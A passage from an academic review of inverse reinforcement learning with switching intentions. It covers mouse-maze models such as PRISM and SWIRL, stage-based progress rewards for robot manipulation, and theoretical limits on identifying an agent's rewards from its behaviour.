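Each round of EM calculates these probabilities, trains the network to predict them, and refits each reward by inverse action-value iteration. On the maze data, training also penalized the network for changing its weights from one step to the next, which reduces flicker.

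For three intentions and 500 steps, the first calculation takes about 1,500 evaluations, compared with 4,500 for HIQL. This made little difference in the maze, where each round took 1.92 seconds, of which the calculation took 0.03 and fitting the three rewards took 1.8. Avoiding the 16,129 states of history-dependent SWIRL matters more than this reduction in evaluations.

| Method | Maze data for thirsty mice | Rewards found | Reported running time |
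|---|---|---|---|
| DIRL | 200 selected trips of about 20 steps | Water, home | 20 minutes on a laptop |
| HIQL | The same 200 trips | "Thirsty", "tired" | – |
| History-dependent SWIRL (L = 2) | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | Water, home, explore | 15–30 minutes on a data-centre GPU |
| PRISM | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | Water, home, explore | About 5 minutes on a laptop GPU |

The number of rewards depended on how the researchers prepared the data. The selected trips were short and similar, so they left out most of the wandering that took up 84% of the mice's time, and DIRL and HIQL found no separate exploration reward in them. All four methods identified the port and the way home as important without either being specified in advance, although the simple rule used by Rosenberg and colleagues describes much the same three kinds of behaviour.

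### Seeing the action before predicting it

On held-out maze data, PRISM had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for history-dependent SWIRL. PRISM therefore assigned the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52%, while SWIRL assigned it 48%. Sheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to a network that learns how much history to use.

But the network's input at step i includes aᵢ, the action the model is supposed to predict. Suppose one intention turns left 90% of the time, another turns right 90% of the time, and a mouse turns at random. A model that weights the intentions before the turn can do no better than give each direction a probability of 50%, for a score of −0.69. A network that receives the turn as input can put all its weight on the intention that favors that turn, giving it a probability of 90% whether it is left or right. The score is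 then −0.11, but the "probabilities" of the two turns add up to 1.8 instead of 1.

History-dependent SWIRL doesn't have this advantage, because its forward pass weights the intentions using only earlier actions. Sheng and colleagues don't say exactly how they computed the test score, but the likelihood in their model uses the network's weights in this way.

The size of the effect is uncertain, though the penalties on changing weights probably limit it in the maze. Sheng and colleagues say that a preliminary variant, in which switching depends on the previous step's observation, had a comparable log-likelihood. That suggests the current action doesn't account for the whole lead, but they give no figures. Replacing the current action with the previous one in the network's input would show how large the effect is.

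Sheng and colleagues also did not compare PRISM with the strongest available version of SWIRL. They used L = 2, although Ke and colleagues had already found that L = 3 and L = 4 predicted the same mice's behavior better.

The counts made by Rosenberg and colleagues give 1.22 bits per junction, which equals a log-likelihood of −0.84. A random walker in this maze spends about a quarter of its steps at dead ends, where it can only turn back. Including those steps would bring the average to about −0.63, close to PRISM's score. The comparison is approximate because Rosenberg and colleagues fitted each mouse separately and scored only the exploration. Still, a model with no rewards seems to predict the mice about as well, so a high likelihood is weak evidence that the mice were pursuing the inferred rewards.

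### An agent that gets frustrated

Sheng and colleagues also built a five-by-five grid in which an agent switches between two aims, reaching a far corner ("goal") and returning to the start ("abandon"), depending on a hidden count. Each time the agent meets a barrier, the count c rises by one and the agent switches aims with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9. The count returns to zero after a switch. The chance of switching is therefore 15% at the first barrier, 30% at the second and 45% at the third, so the agent gets past three barriers without switching 33% of the time.

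A fixed switching table can't represent this, but a recurrent network can learn to count barriers. In five-fold tests on 1,024 paths, PRISM had the highest held-out log-likelihood and HIQL was close behind. The network again received the current action as input, this time without penalties on changing its weights.

The value errors are more informative because they depend only on the learned rewards. Smaller numbers are better.

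| Method | Rewards | Error for "goal" | Error for "abandon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Inverse action-value iteration | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 1 | 5.32 | 6.67 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 1 | 6.61 | 6.76 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error under both intentions, but the single reward had a lower error on "goal". The difference is small, about the same as the variation in PRISM's error between folds. It may exist because a single reward must blend the two aims and leans towards the more common one. Zhu and colleagues noticed this lean in their own version of the grid, where the one-reward policy resembled "goal" more than "abandon".

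PRISM had the lowest average error over the two aims. HIQL fits its rewards in the same way, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of the network, which was 0.11 on "goal" and 0.52 on "abandon". The gain is modest for an environment designed to need memory. The test didn't include history-dependent SWIRL, which could at least have learned that switches happen at barriers.

### Four phases of handling objects

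BridgeData V2 is a collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. Sheng and colleagues describe their work on it as the first use of IRL with multiple intentions on a large robotic manipulation dataset. PRISM needs a finite list of states and actions, so they passed each camera image through a pre-trained image network and sorted the results into 2,048 clusters, which served as states. They sorted the arm's movements into 32 actions in the same way. A typical recording covered only about eight states, with about seven steps in each.

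With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that Sheng and colleagues named approach/depart, grasp, carry and idle. The boundaries were sharp, and the phases looked similar across objects and settings. Sheng and colleagues judged this by looking at examples, and didn't compare the phases with human labels or PRISM with another segmentation method.

The phases could be useful for dividing up robot recordings, but they are poor evidence about aims. PRISM gave the same label to an arm approaching an object and an arm moving away from it, which are the same type of movement but have opposite purposes. Grasping is also easy to recognize from the command that closes the gripper, which the network receives as input. Sorting the commands into four groups without using rewards might have produced similar phases, but Sheng and colleagues didn't try this.

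The results also depended on the image network. One alternative, SigLIP2, put visibly different images into the same state more often, and PRISM's predictions were worse with it.

### How many intentions?

Held-out likelihood is a common way to choose the size of a model, because a model with too many parameters usually fits its training data well and new data badly. PRISM's scores never reached that point. These are its average log-likelihoods per step on held-out data:

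| Intentions | Maze | BridgeData V2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

Sheng and colleagues report their maze results for three intentions and describe a plateau from four onwards, although the gains only get smaller and don't stop. Going from three intentions to four adds 0.059, about three quarters of PRISM's lead over history-dependent SWIRL. On the robot data, the score was still climbing quickly at six intentions, but Sheng and colleagues settled on four because the additional intentions produced very short segments, such as brief gripper adjustments, that no longer had a recognizable meaning.

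Part of the rise may come from the network receiving the current action as input. With as many intentions as actions, it could assign one intention to each action and predict every step almost perfectly. The maze has four actions, and the gains there shrink from the fourth intention on. The robot data have 32 actions, and the gains are still large at six intentions. This explanation predicts that pattern, but extra intentions could also improve a score computed without the current action, because real behaviour always contains more detail than a few rewards can describe.

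The type of network also matters. In the maze, a Transformer with three intentions scored −0.871, the same as a model with one intention, so it found no useful division. Sheng and colleagues nonetheless say that all three types of network they tried improved steadily with more intentions.

Choosing the number of intentions in the other models also depended partly on judgement. For the mice with two spouts, two and three intentions looked equally reasonable by BIC, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because the result made more biological sense. Ke and colleagues' maze score levelled off only after four intentions, but they presented three because the fourth just split exploration into two similar rewards.

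When researchers choose the number of intentions because it gives readable results, they weaken a common argument for these models, that intentions which are easy to name must be real. If researchers discard the versions with intentions they can't name, the versions left will have intentions they can name, whether or not the animal had them.

Mone and colleagues raise a related objection to models that group behaviour and learn rewards together. When the result is poor, it is hard to tell whether the grouping or the reward learning failed. Their method avoids this by grouping first, but it can't find a switch within a demonstration.

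### Behaviour without boundaries

Some of the researchers behind history-dependent SWIRL have since questioned whether behaviour should have sharp boundaries at all. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, give the example of a mouse grooming its side, which combines grooming with turning. A model that allows only one label at a time has to choose between them or invent a third. Their method lets several "motifs" be active at once:

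Q(s,a) = φ(s,a) · u(t)

The list φ(s,a) describes each action in terms of shared motifs, which the method learns from how actions change the state. The weights u(t) can vary smoothly over time. This returns to DIRL's idea of a changing mixture, but the method mixes components of behaviour and then calculates rewards from the mixture. In a simulated grid with nine tasks, the method recovered the reward for each task from one shared set of motifs.

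For the mouse maze, Wang and colleagues still assume the animal switches between separate strategies, each with its own reward. They use the smoothly changing weights for continuous body movements, but don't recover rewards there because the necessary state values are too hard to compute.

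## 2024 to 2026: Stage-by-stage rewards for training robots from video

Most recent robot methods start from labelled stages, whereas PRISM had to discover its phases in BridgeData and windowed SWIRL found its segments from changes in motion. A person or a vision-language model (a neural network trained on both images and text) can name the stages of folding a shirt, so whether behaviour has natural boundaries matters less to someone who only wants a robot to do the task. These methods train a network to estimate from camera images how far a task has advanced, and use that estimate as the reward.

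In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that a progress reward, unlike a reward for final success, can show that a robot is standing still or undoing its earlier work. They also find that the field lacks a shared framework. The methods differ in where their stage labels come from and in how the robot uses the reward.

### Stage tests in a simulator

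*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) defines stages using yes-or-no tests that a simulator can run at every step. For opening a cabinet door, the tests check whether the robot has grasped the handle, whether the door is open far enough, and whether the door is stationary. These tests took seven lines of code, while the benchmark's handmade reward for the same task has more than 100 lines and took over a month to write.

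Rewarding the robot only for its stage number would give it no guidance within a stage, so DrS adds a classifier for each stage. It first labels every practice run with the highest stage the run reached. The classifier for stage k then learns to distinguish states in runs that got past stage k from states in runs that did not. The reward for arriving at state s′ in stage k is

R(s′) = k + α tanh(D_k(s′))

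where D_k is the classifier's output, tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1, and α is 1/3. Suppose a state in stage 1 is three times as common in the runs that got past the stage as in the others. A well-trained classifier would output ln 3, whose tanh is 0.8, so the reward is 1 + 0.8/3 = 1.27. Every state in stage 2 pays more than 1.66. A step in an earlier stage therefore never pays more than a step in a later one, which windowed SWIRL couldn't guarantee.

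Demonstrations are optional in DrS and count as successful runs. Mu and colleagues used 100 or 200 demonstrations for each type of task. They learned rewards on 74 objects to pick up, 10 taps and 4 cabinet doors, then used those rewards to train new agents on about 1,600 other objects, 50 taps and 6 doors. The new agents did better than agents rewarded by stage number alone. On objects and taps, they did about as well as agents trained with the handmade reward.

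When a single classifier for overall success replaced the stages, an agent still learned to pick up the training objects about as well, but the resulting reward could not train a new agent on the test objects. Two stages were enough to make the reward reusable, though learning was slower than with three.

A reward from GAIL, an imitation method, also failed on the test objects, even when Mu and colleagues combined it with the stage numbers. GAIL trains a classifier to separate demonstrations from the agent's own attempts. As the agent improves, the two become alike, and the classifier ends up giving both a probability of one half. A classifier that separates successes from failures avoids this problem, because those stay different however skilled the agent becomes.

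### Stage labels as the true reward

Stage tests are harder to run outside a simulator. Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, use labelled video instead. Their method, REDS, needs a stage label for every frame of a demonstration. The labels came from the benchmark's code for simulated tasks and from human annotators for furniture assembly. Kim and colleagues treat the stage number, which rises in steps over time, as the true reward.

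The REDS network takes recent images and a text description of a subtask, and outputs a reward. It is trained to match the stage number under a distance called EPIC, which ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. For a reward that depends only on the state, the correction for shaping subtracts a constant, so the network in effect learns to output a reward that correlates with the stage number. A second loss term makes later frames of a demonstration score higher than earlier ones, so that the reward also rises within a stage.

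A third term trains the network to match each video clip with the text for its subtask. During practice, REDS picks the subtask whose text best matches the recent images and computes the reward for that subtask.

Expert videos contain no failures, so Kim and colleagues let an agent practise with the first version of the reward and then retrained the network on both the videos and the agent's attempts. If the match between images and text falls below a threshold set from the demonstrations, REDS marks the subtask as failed and gives the rest of the attempt the same label. The agent therefore gets no credit for appearing to reach later stages.

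On eight simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, agents learned faster with REDS than with the other learned rewards, and on some tasks they outperformed agents trained with the handmade reward. Performance dropped significantly when Kim and colleagues removed the subtask text from the network.

They also measured the EPIC distance on unseen recordings. Converted to correlations, the distances are 0.99 between the learned reward and the stage labels for furniture assembly, but only 0.42 to 0.56 between the learned and handmade rewards on four simulated tasks. Agents can evidently learn well from a reward that correlates only moderately with a handmade one.

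In the furniture task, a real robot had to attach a table leg. After training on 300 demonstrations, the robot completed 1.10 subtasks on average, and 150 practice episodes with REDS raised this to 2.45. With DrS, the average rose from 1.05 to 1.10, even though a person identified the stages for DrS. An earlier robot trained on 500 demonstrations without practice completed 1.8. REDS still had trouble detecting small changes, such as the leg turning as the robot screwed it in.

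### How far along is a T-shirt?

Many video rewards measure progress by elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a recording gets a label of 0.5. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SARM* that this fails for folding T-shirts, because some shirts take much longer to flatten than others, so the same flat shirt could get any label from 0.2 to 0.8.

For SARM, annotators watched the recordings and marked where each stage began and ended. The team left out recordings with a missing stage or a serious mistake. Each stage k then gets a fixed share ᾱ_k of the total progress, equal to the average fraction of the time that demonstrators spent on it. A frame at time t in stage k has the label

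y_t = P_k−1 + ᾱ_k (t − s_k) / (e_k − s_k)

where P_k−1 is the sum of the earlier shares, and s_k and e_k are the times at which the stage starts and ends. In one set of labels, grabbing the shirt gets 5%, moving it to the centre 5%, flattening it 25%, folding it 55% and putting it away 10%. A frame halfway through flattening is therefore labelled 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.225, whether the flattening took ten seconds or a minute.

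During execution, one network identifies the current stage from nine images and the robot's joint positions. The images are the first frame of the recording and eight more at one-second intervals. A second network estimates progress within that stage. To teach both networks about setbacks, the team added earlier frames in reverse order to the end of training clips, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

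Chen and colleagues had 700 labelled recordings and kept a tenth for testing. They also had SARM sort 36 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. It got 35 right, compared with 27 for ReWiND, the best of the earlier methods. Without the reversed frames, SARM got 30 right.

They then used SARM to choose which parts of the demonstrations a robot should imitate. For each moment, they calculated how much the predicted progress changed over the next 25 actions, a little under a second. A moment got full weight if its pace would finish the whole task in about 90 seconds, a partial weight if progress was slower, and no weight if progress went backwards. Behavioural cloning with these weights could use 200 hours of recordings, far more than anyone had labelled.

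The table shows the number of successes in 12 trials. All four policies started from the same pre-trained robot policy.

| Training | From a flat shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all 200 hours | 1 | 0 |
| Cloning, the 20 hours of recordings under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weighted cloning with ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| Weighted cloning with SARM | 10 | 8 |

Choosing whole recordings by their length helped with flat shirts but not with crumpled ones. The gap between 8 and 0 is far too large to be luck. The gap between 8 and 3 is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time. SARM and ReWiND also differ in their labels and networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stages.

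The weighting uses speed as a measure of quality, so a demonstration in which someone smooths the fabric slowly and carefully gets less weight than a rushed one if both finish the stage.

### Letting a model draw the boundaries

Annotating hundreds of videos by hand for every new task takes a lot of work. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) uses a vision-language model instead. Given a description of the task and frames from a demonstration, the model returns the first and last frame of each stage. The number of stages it finds can vary between recordings, so the method, STDR, sets K to a typical number. Two smaller networks then learn to recognize the stage k (counting from 0) and the progress p within it, and the reward at each step is (k + p)/K, or 1 for success.

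Yang and colleagues used 30 demonstrations for each of 14 simulated tasks. Agents trained with STDR pulled a cube to its target in 96% of trials and pushed one there in 94%, about the same as with handmade rewards. They picked up a cube in 63% of trials, compared with 96% with the handmade reward. A policy that imitated the same demonstrations succeeded in 6% to 13% of trials on these tasks, although, unlike the agents, it was not trained by trial and error.

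In two other tasks, opening a window and pressing a button, Yang and colleagues removed each part of the reward in turn. Agents with only the stage number learned slowly and unevenly, while those with only a measure of overall progress had a lower final success rate. Both parts seem to help, at least in short tasks like these.

*ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied machine labelling to about 400,000 recordings from 30 datasets, including BridgeData V2. It gives longer stages more of the progress, but keeps each stage's weight between 0.75 and 1.25. If one of four stages takes 70% of the time and the others take 10% each, the long stage gets 36% of the progress and the others 21% each. Within a stage, progress follows how much the image changes, so it nearly stops when the robot does. A real robot learning to stack bowls from 50 demonstrations scored 83.3% when this reward guided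 its training and 70.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

The successor to SARM avoids defining new stages for each task. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SARM2*, found that 21 basic actions covered more than 90% of the time in recordings of 100 tasks. One network recognizes the current action, and its output determines which specialized parts of a second network estimate progress. The target for that estimate is −(T − t)/T, where t is the elapsed time and T is the length of the recording. The SARM team had criticized labels based on elapsed time, but Chen and colleagues found this one easier to use with robot attempts of varying length.

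Across ten tasks, SARM2's mean squared error was 0.020. It rose to 0.026 when all actions shared the same way of combining the specialized parts, and to 0.034 without action recognition. The team then used SARM2 for reinforcement learning on a real robot, after people had labelled about 100 of its attempts. Each practice method in the table started from the policy in the second row and ran for three rounds.

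| Training | Flat shorts (of 12) | Crumpled shorts (of 12) | Whiteboard (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SARM2 reward, demonstrations only | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Practice, reward for success only | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Practice, Robometer reward | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Practice, SARM2 reward | 12 | 8 | 18 |

Robometer, a general-purpose reward model without explicit stages, is about 20 times as large as SARM2. The results show that a more accurate reward can make practice much more productive. But nobody trained the robot with the version of SARM2 that had no action recognition, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from the stages.

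### Setbacks and loopholes

Progress labels usually only rise in a successful demonstration, but a robot that is still learning will drop things. According to *Yuheng* (2026), labels based on elapsed time make a model too optimistic when the robot stalls or goes backwards. *Grana* (2026) describes labels that reset progress in the current subtask to zero after a failure but keep the credit for completed subtasks.

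STDR rewards the robot at every step for its current level of progress, which works as long as the episode continues after success. If success ended the episode, a robot receiving 0.9 per step just short of the goal could collect more reward by waiting there for two steps than by finishing for a reward of 1.

*Event2Reward* (2026) avoids this by paying for changes in progress:

r = r_env + β(γp′ − p)

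Here r_env is the environment's own reward, p and p′ are the progress before and after the step, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, a robot that raises progress from 0.2 to 0.6 gains 0.394. If it then drops the object and progress falls back to 0.2, it loses 0.402, so it can't accumulate reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same object.

This protection fails if the network's estimate of progress is wrong. During practice, a robot reaches states that no training video contains, and the network may wrongly give some of them high scores. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) describes a check that compares forward and backward estimates of progress and treats a large disagreement as a sign that the state is unfamiliar. STDR also checks whether the robot is holding the object. When Yang and colleagues removed this check, the robot often moved to the target with an empty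 gripper.

### Progress compared with IRL

A progress model learns what a task looks like at each stage, and REDS does this from videos with no recorded actions. None of these methods is IRL in the strict sense, because a progress model doesn't compare the demonstrator's actions with other possible actions.

This simplification makes camera images and soft fabric manageable, because the reward model doesn't need a list of states, a model of how actions change them, or a solution to a planning problem for every candidate reward. REDS also needs no record of the robot's commands, so Kim and colleagues could train it on videos of one robot arm and use the reward to train another. The stages have known meanings, so researchers don't have to guess what they represent, as they would with states inferred from a mouse's behavior.

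However, these numbers no longer describe what the demonstrator wanted. SARM gives folding eleven times as much progress as grabbing the shirt only because folding takes eleven times as long. A more detailed set of SARM labels assigns 8% of the progress to rotating the shirt by 90 degrees, though the demonstrator may have turned it only to make the next fold easier to reach. An IRL method with a model of the task could explain the turn as a step towards a folded shirt, without giving it any reward of its own.

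The labels also fix what counts as a stage and, in STDR, the order of the stages. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that STDR is less suited to tasks whose steps can be done in different orders. *GORDON* (2026) describes a way to regain some of the ability to discover stages that is lost when they are labelled. The method first learns a reward from the distance to demonstrated goals, then finds the stages from how that reward changes over time. Its average success rate on four long tasks was 74.4%. But as *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) points out, the times at which events happen don't alone define a reward or establish that a task is complete.

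Event2Reward explicitly separates its progress bonus from the environment reward. The bonus is potential-based shaping, so if the predicted progress depends only on the state, the bonus can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The environment reward alone then determines the goal of the task, and someone still has to define that reward.

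## What a segmented demonstration can and cannot identify

Event2Reward can separate its progress bonus from the task reward because a person has defined the task. When a method infers subgoals from behaviour, nobody has made that separation. The demonstrator may have wanted each subgoal for its own sake or only as a step towards something else, and a recording can look the same either way.

### Three accounts of one walk

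An agent walks from A to B and then to C, where the trip ends. Each place is four steps from the other two, and each step gives a reward of −1. C is behind a locked door, and the key is at B. At least three explanations fit this walk.

- **Two subgoals.** The agent has a reward of 20 at B until it gets there, then a reward of 20 at C.
- **A reward with memory.** The state records whether the agent has visited B, much as the progress index does. Reaching C pays 20 after a visit to B and 10 without one, perhaps because the agent likes to see a friend on the way.
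- **One final goal.** Reaching C pays 20 and nothing else pays anything. The agent goes to B only for the key.

All three predict the recorded walk, but their predictions differ under other conditions. Suppose the agent starts with the key. If C is its only goal, it skips B, because going straight to C earns 20 − 4 = 16 and going through B earns 12. With the memory reward, it still visits B, because going straight earns 6 and going through B earns 12. Suppose instead that a fallen tree blocks the way to B and a spare key is at D, four steps from both A and C. The trip through D earns 12 with the final goal and 2 with the memory reward, so an agent with either reward makes the trip. An agent with two subgoals never heads for C, because its reward for C takes effect only after it has reached B.

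| Conditions | Two subgoals | Reward with memory | One final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key at B, as recorded | B, then C | B, then C | B, then C |
| Key already in hand | B, then C | B, then C | Straight to C |
| B blocked, spare key at D | Never starts for C | D, then C | D, then C |

The two new conditions together distinguish all three accounts, which no number of repetitions of the original walk can do for any of them. The prediction for two subgoals also depends on the switching rule. If the agent can switch at random moments, as in HIQL, it will eventually give up on B and set off for C.

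A positive reward at B doesn't show that B is one of the agent's goals either. The agent whose only goal is C would behave exactly the same if 5 of its 20 points were moved to the moment it picks up the key at B, because this change is potential-based shaping. With the key already in hand, for example, it would still go straight to C, which earns 11, rather than through B, which earns 7.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal definition of intention that covers such cases. An agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a causal path leads from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. Fetching the key is on such a path, so the agent intends to fetch it but wants it only as a means. A segment labelled "going to B" may therefore correctly identify what the agent intended without showing anything about what it valued.

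### Watching the agent in other environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what an experimenter can learn by changing the agent's environment. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that each state gives it the same reward in every environment. The experimenter knows how actions change the state and, in the main version, sees what the agent would do in every state.

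No experiment can rule out a constant reward or determine a reward's scale and zero point. Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity and consider it mostly harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. They call any other ambiguity about the reward experimental ambiguity, which remains only because the experimenter has not tried the right environments.

In one example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a cell x. It might also like another cell, y, but not enough to give up x for it. New walls can reveal this. If the agent chooses y when x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and stays where it arrives, then y must be worth at least γ⁷ times as much as x, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, that is about 48%.

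If the experimenter can build any environment, a few are enough to find each state's reward relative to the best and worst states. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state or move to its partner. Each choice shows which of the two the agent prefers, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. The agent then chooses between staying in another state and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent shows where that state's reward lies between the two extremes. The experimenter can do this for all the states at once, so 100 states need about 21 environments for an accuracy of 0.01.

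Real experimenters can't change an environment this freely, so Amin and Singh also tested a version where they could only move the walls of a ten-by-ten maze. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts got some cell's reward wrong by more than 5.

Their guarantee doesn't carry over directly to an agent with several rewards, because a different reward may drive its behaviour in a new environment. Each local reward also has its own arbitrary scale. If an optimal agent wants B for the first half of a trip and C for the second, doubling the reward at B doesn't change its behaviour, so we can't tell from the demonstration which it wanted more. Offering the agent a choice between B and C would normally reveal this, but most switching models allow only one reward to be active at a time.

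### Immediate reward or future value

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an optimal agent's choices show which action is best but not by how much. A Boltzmann agent reveals more, because it makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out how much more. The agent in that paper receives a bonus for varying its choices on top of its reward, so its optimal policy is a Boltzmann policy. The observer is assumed to know the exact probability of every action, the dynamics, the discount factor γ and the size λ of the bonus.

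Even so, the observer can choose any value v(s) for each state and find exactly one reward that fits:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a, and the sum is the average value of the next state. The mouse maze has 127 nodes and four actions, so a reward that depends on node and action has 508 numbers. The probabilities at each node must add up to 1, so they supply only 381 independent constraints. More data of the same kind can't determine the other 127 numbers. A model with K such rewards has 127K undetermined numbers.

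This happens because an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and behaviour depends only on their sum. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether B is a goal in itself or just a step towards C. Suppose an agent next to B can either step to B, from where it always continues to C, or end the trip with no reward. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it steps to B 86% of the time. This fits a reward of 1.8 at B and none at C, but it also fits no reward at B and a reward of 2 at C, which is worth 1.8 after discounting. Observing a less patient agent with the same reward function and γ = 0.5 would distinguish the two cases. It would step to B 86% of the time if the reward were at B, but 73% of the time if it were at C.

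Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward but have different discount factors, or live in sufficiently different environments, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. Subtracting one agent's equation from the other's removes the unknown reward and leaves a set of linear equations for the two agents' values. These equations may be nearly redundant, in which case small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward. The observer also has to know both discount factors, which are unknown for mice.

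Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also help. One environment may then be enough, if the agent's moves connect the states in the right way. If the agent must move at every step on a grid coloured like a chessboard, it alternates between black and white squares. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward on every black square and subtracting 1 on every white one does not change the agent's choices. If the agent can also stay put, this particular ambiguity disappears.

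Recent work has extended these limits without removing them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the same problem to econometrics, where Magnac and Thesmar had studied it by 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers continuous states and actions and adds that the reward is also undetermined wherever an optimal agent never goes. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one representative of all the rewards that fit and proves how accurately an observer can estimate it. This makes the target clear, but even a precise estimate of it may be far from the agent's own reward.

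### Aims and planning errors

Amin and Singh assume a perfect planner, and Cao and colleagues assume a Boltzmann one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how the agent plans. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's biases. The observer knows the agent's policy π completely and looks for pairs (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

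Any reward can be part of such a pair, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce π. The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that absurd pairs do very well:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does
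- a planner that picks the worst immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent actually does

These planner-reward pairs contain little more than the information needed to produce π. Every pair that fits must contain that information, so these are among the shortest. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little to a program, so an agent that pursues R sensibly is about as simple as one that has reward −R and consistently acts against it.

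The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, as they are in any ordinary language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. The sign problem doesn't depend on this conjecture.

A poker example shows how two opposite aims can produce the same action. Alice calls with a full house, which only an unlikely four of a kind could beat. She may want Bob's money and believe, based on the odds, that he has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand.

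Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem, because π already includes what the agent would do in all of them and every pair agrees with it. For the same reason, the choice of pair doesn't affect predictions, but it matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, like the Helper in the simulated warehouse. If the Helper got the sign of Alice's reward wrong, it would still predict her actions perfectly, but it would work against her.

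The result shows that IRL needs more than behaviour and simplicity, not that it is impossible. Segmentation methods avoid the problem by assuming a planner, usually a Boltzmann one, so the rewards they infer are only as reliable as that assumption.

### When the agent turns round

Suppose an agent takes ten steps towards B, then turns round and walks to C. It may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted C from the start but been wrong about where C was. It may also have stopped to post a letter, which the recording doesn't show, so that both parts of the walk belong to one plan.

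A switching model would strongly favour the change of mind over a mistake. Suppose each step has probability 0.9 under the reward it suits and 0.05 under the other, as in the earlier example from grid world B. The ten steps are then 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, times as probable under a reward at B as under a reward at C. Even if the probability of a switch is only 5%, a switch is by far the better explanation.

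But this calculation treats every wrong step as a separate mistake. Someone who is wrong about the location of C makes one mistake, and the ten steps follow from it. If this happens on 1% of trips, compared with 5% for the switch, the recording provides little evidence of which occurred. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that repeated mistakes cause errors in methods that assume random noise. The stickiness that keeps segments together can't correct this, because it only guards against short runs of odd steps.

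The recorded state leaves out the letter, just as it leaves out the shopping list at the crossroads. If it included the letter, a single reward would explain the whole walk. The number of segments therefore depends partly on what the observer recorded.

Later trips can help separate these explanations. An agent that was mistaken should go straight to C once it knows the way, and an agent with letters to post should make the detour only when it has a letter. The test with the key is ambiguous in the same way, because an agent that still goes to B with the key in its pocket may value B or may have forgotten about the key.

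### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Baker and colleagues' inverse planning theory describes one such assumption, that other people plan fairly rationally. For segmentation, another natural assumption is that aims rarely change.

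Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an exact method. If the reward can change at every time step, so can the free values in Cao and colleagues' formula, which makes the reward much more ambiguous. Shehab and colleagues therefore look for the reward with the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task and extends one reward backwards for as long as it can explain the policy, then starts another. Because each interval reaches back as far as possible, no other division can have fewer switches. Unlike EM, the algorithm can't get stuck in a local optimum.

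The method was tested on an agent that switched rewards five times in 50 steps on a five-by-five grid. It found every switch when given the agent's exact policy, but needed a huge number of demonstrations when the policy had to be estimated from them.

| Demonstrations | Switches found, on average | Match with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
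| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

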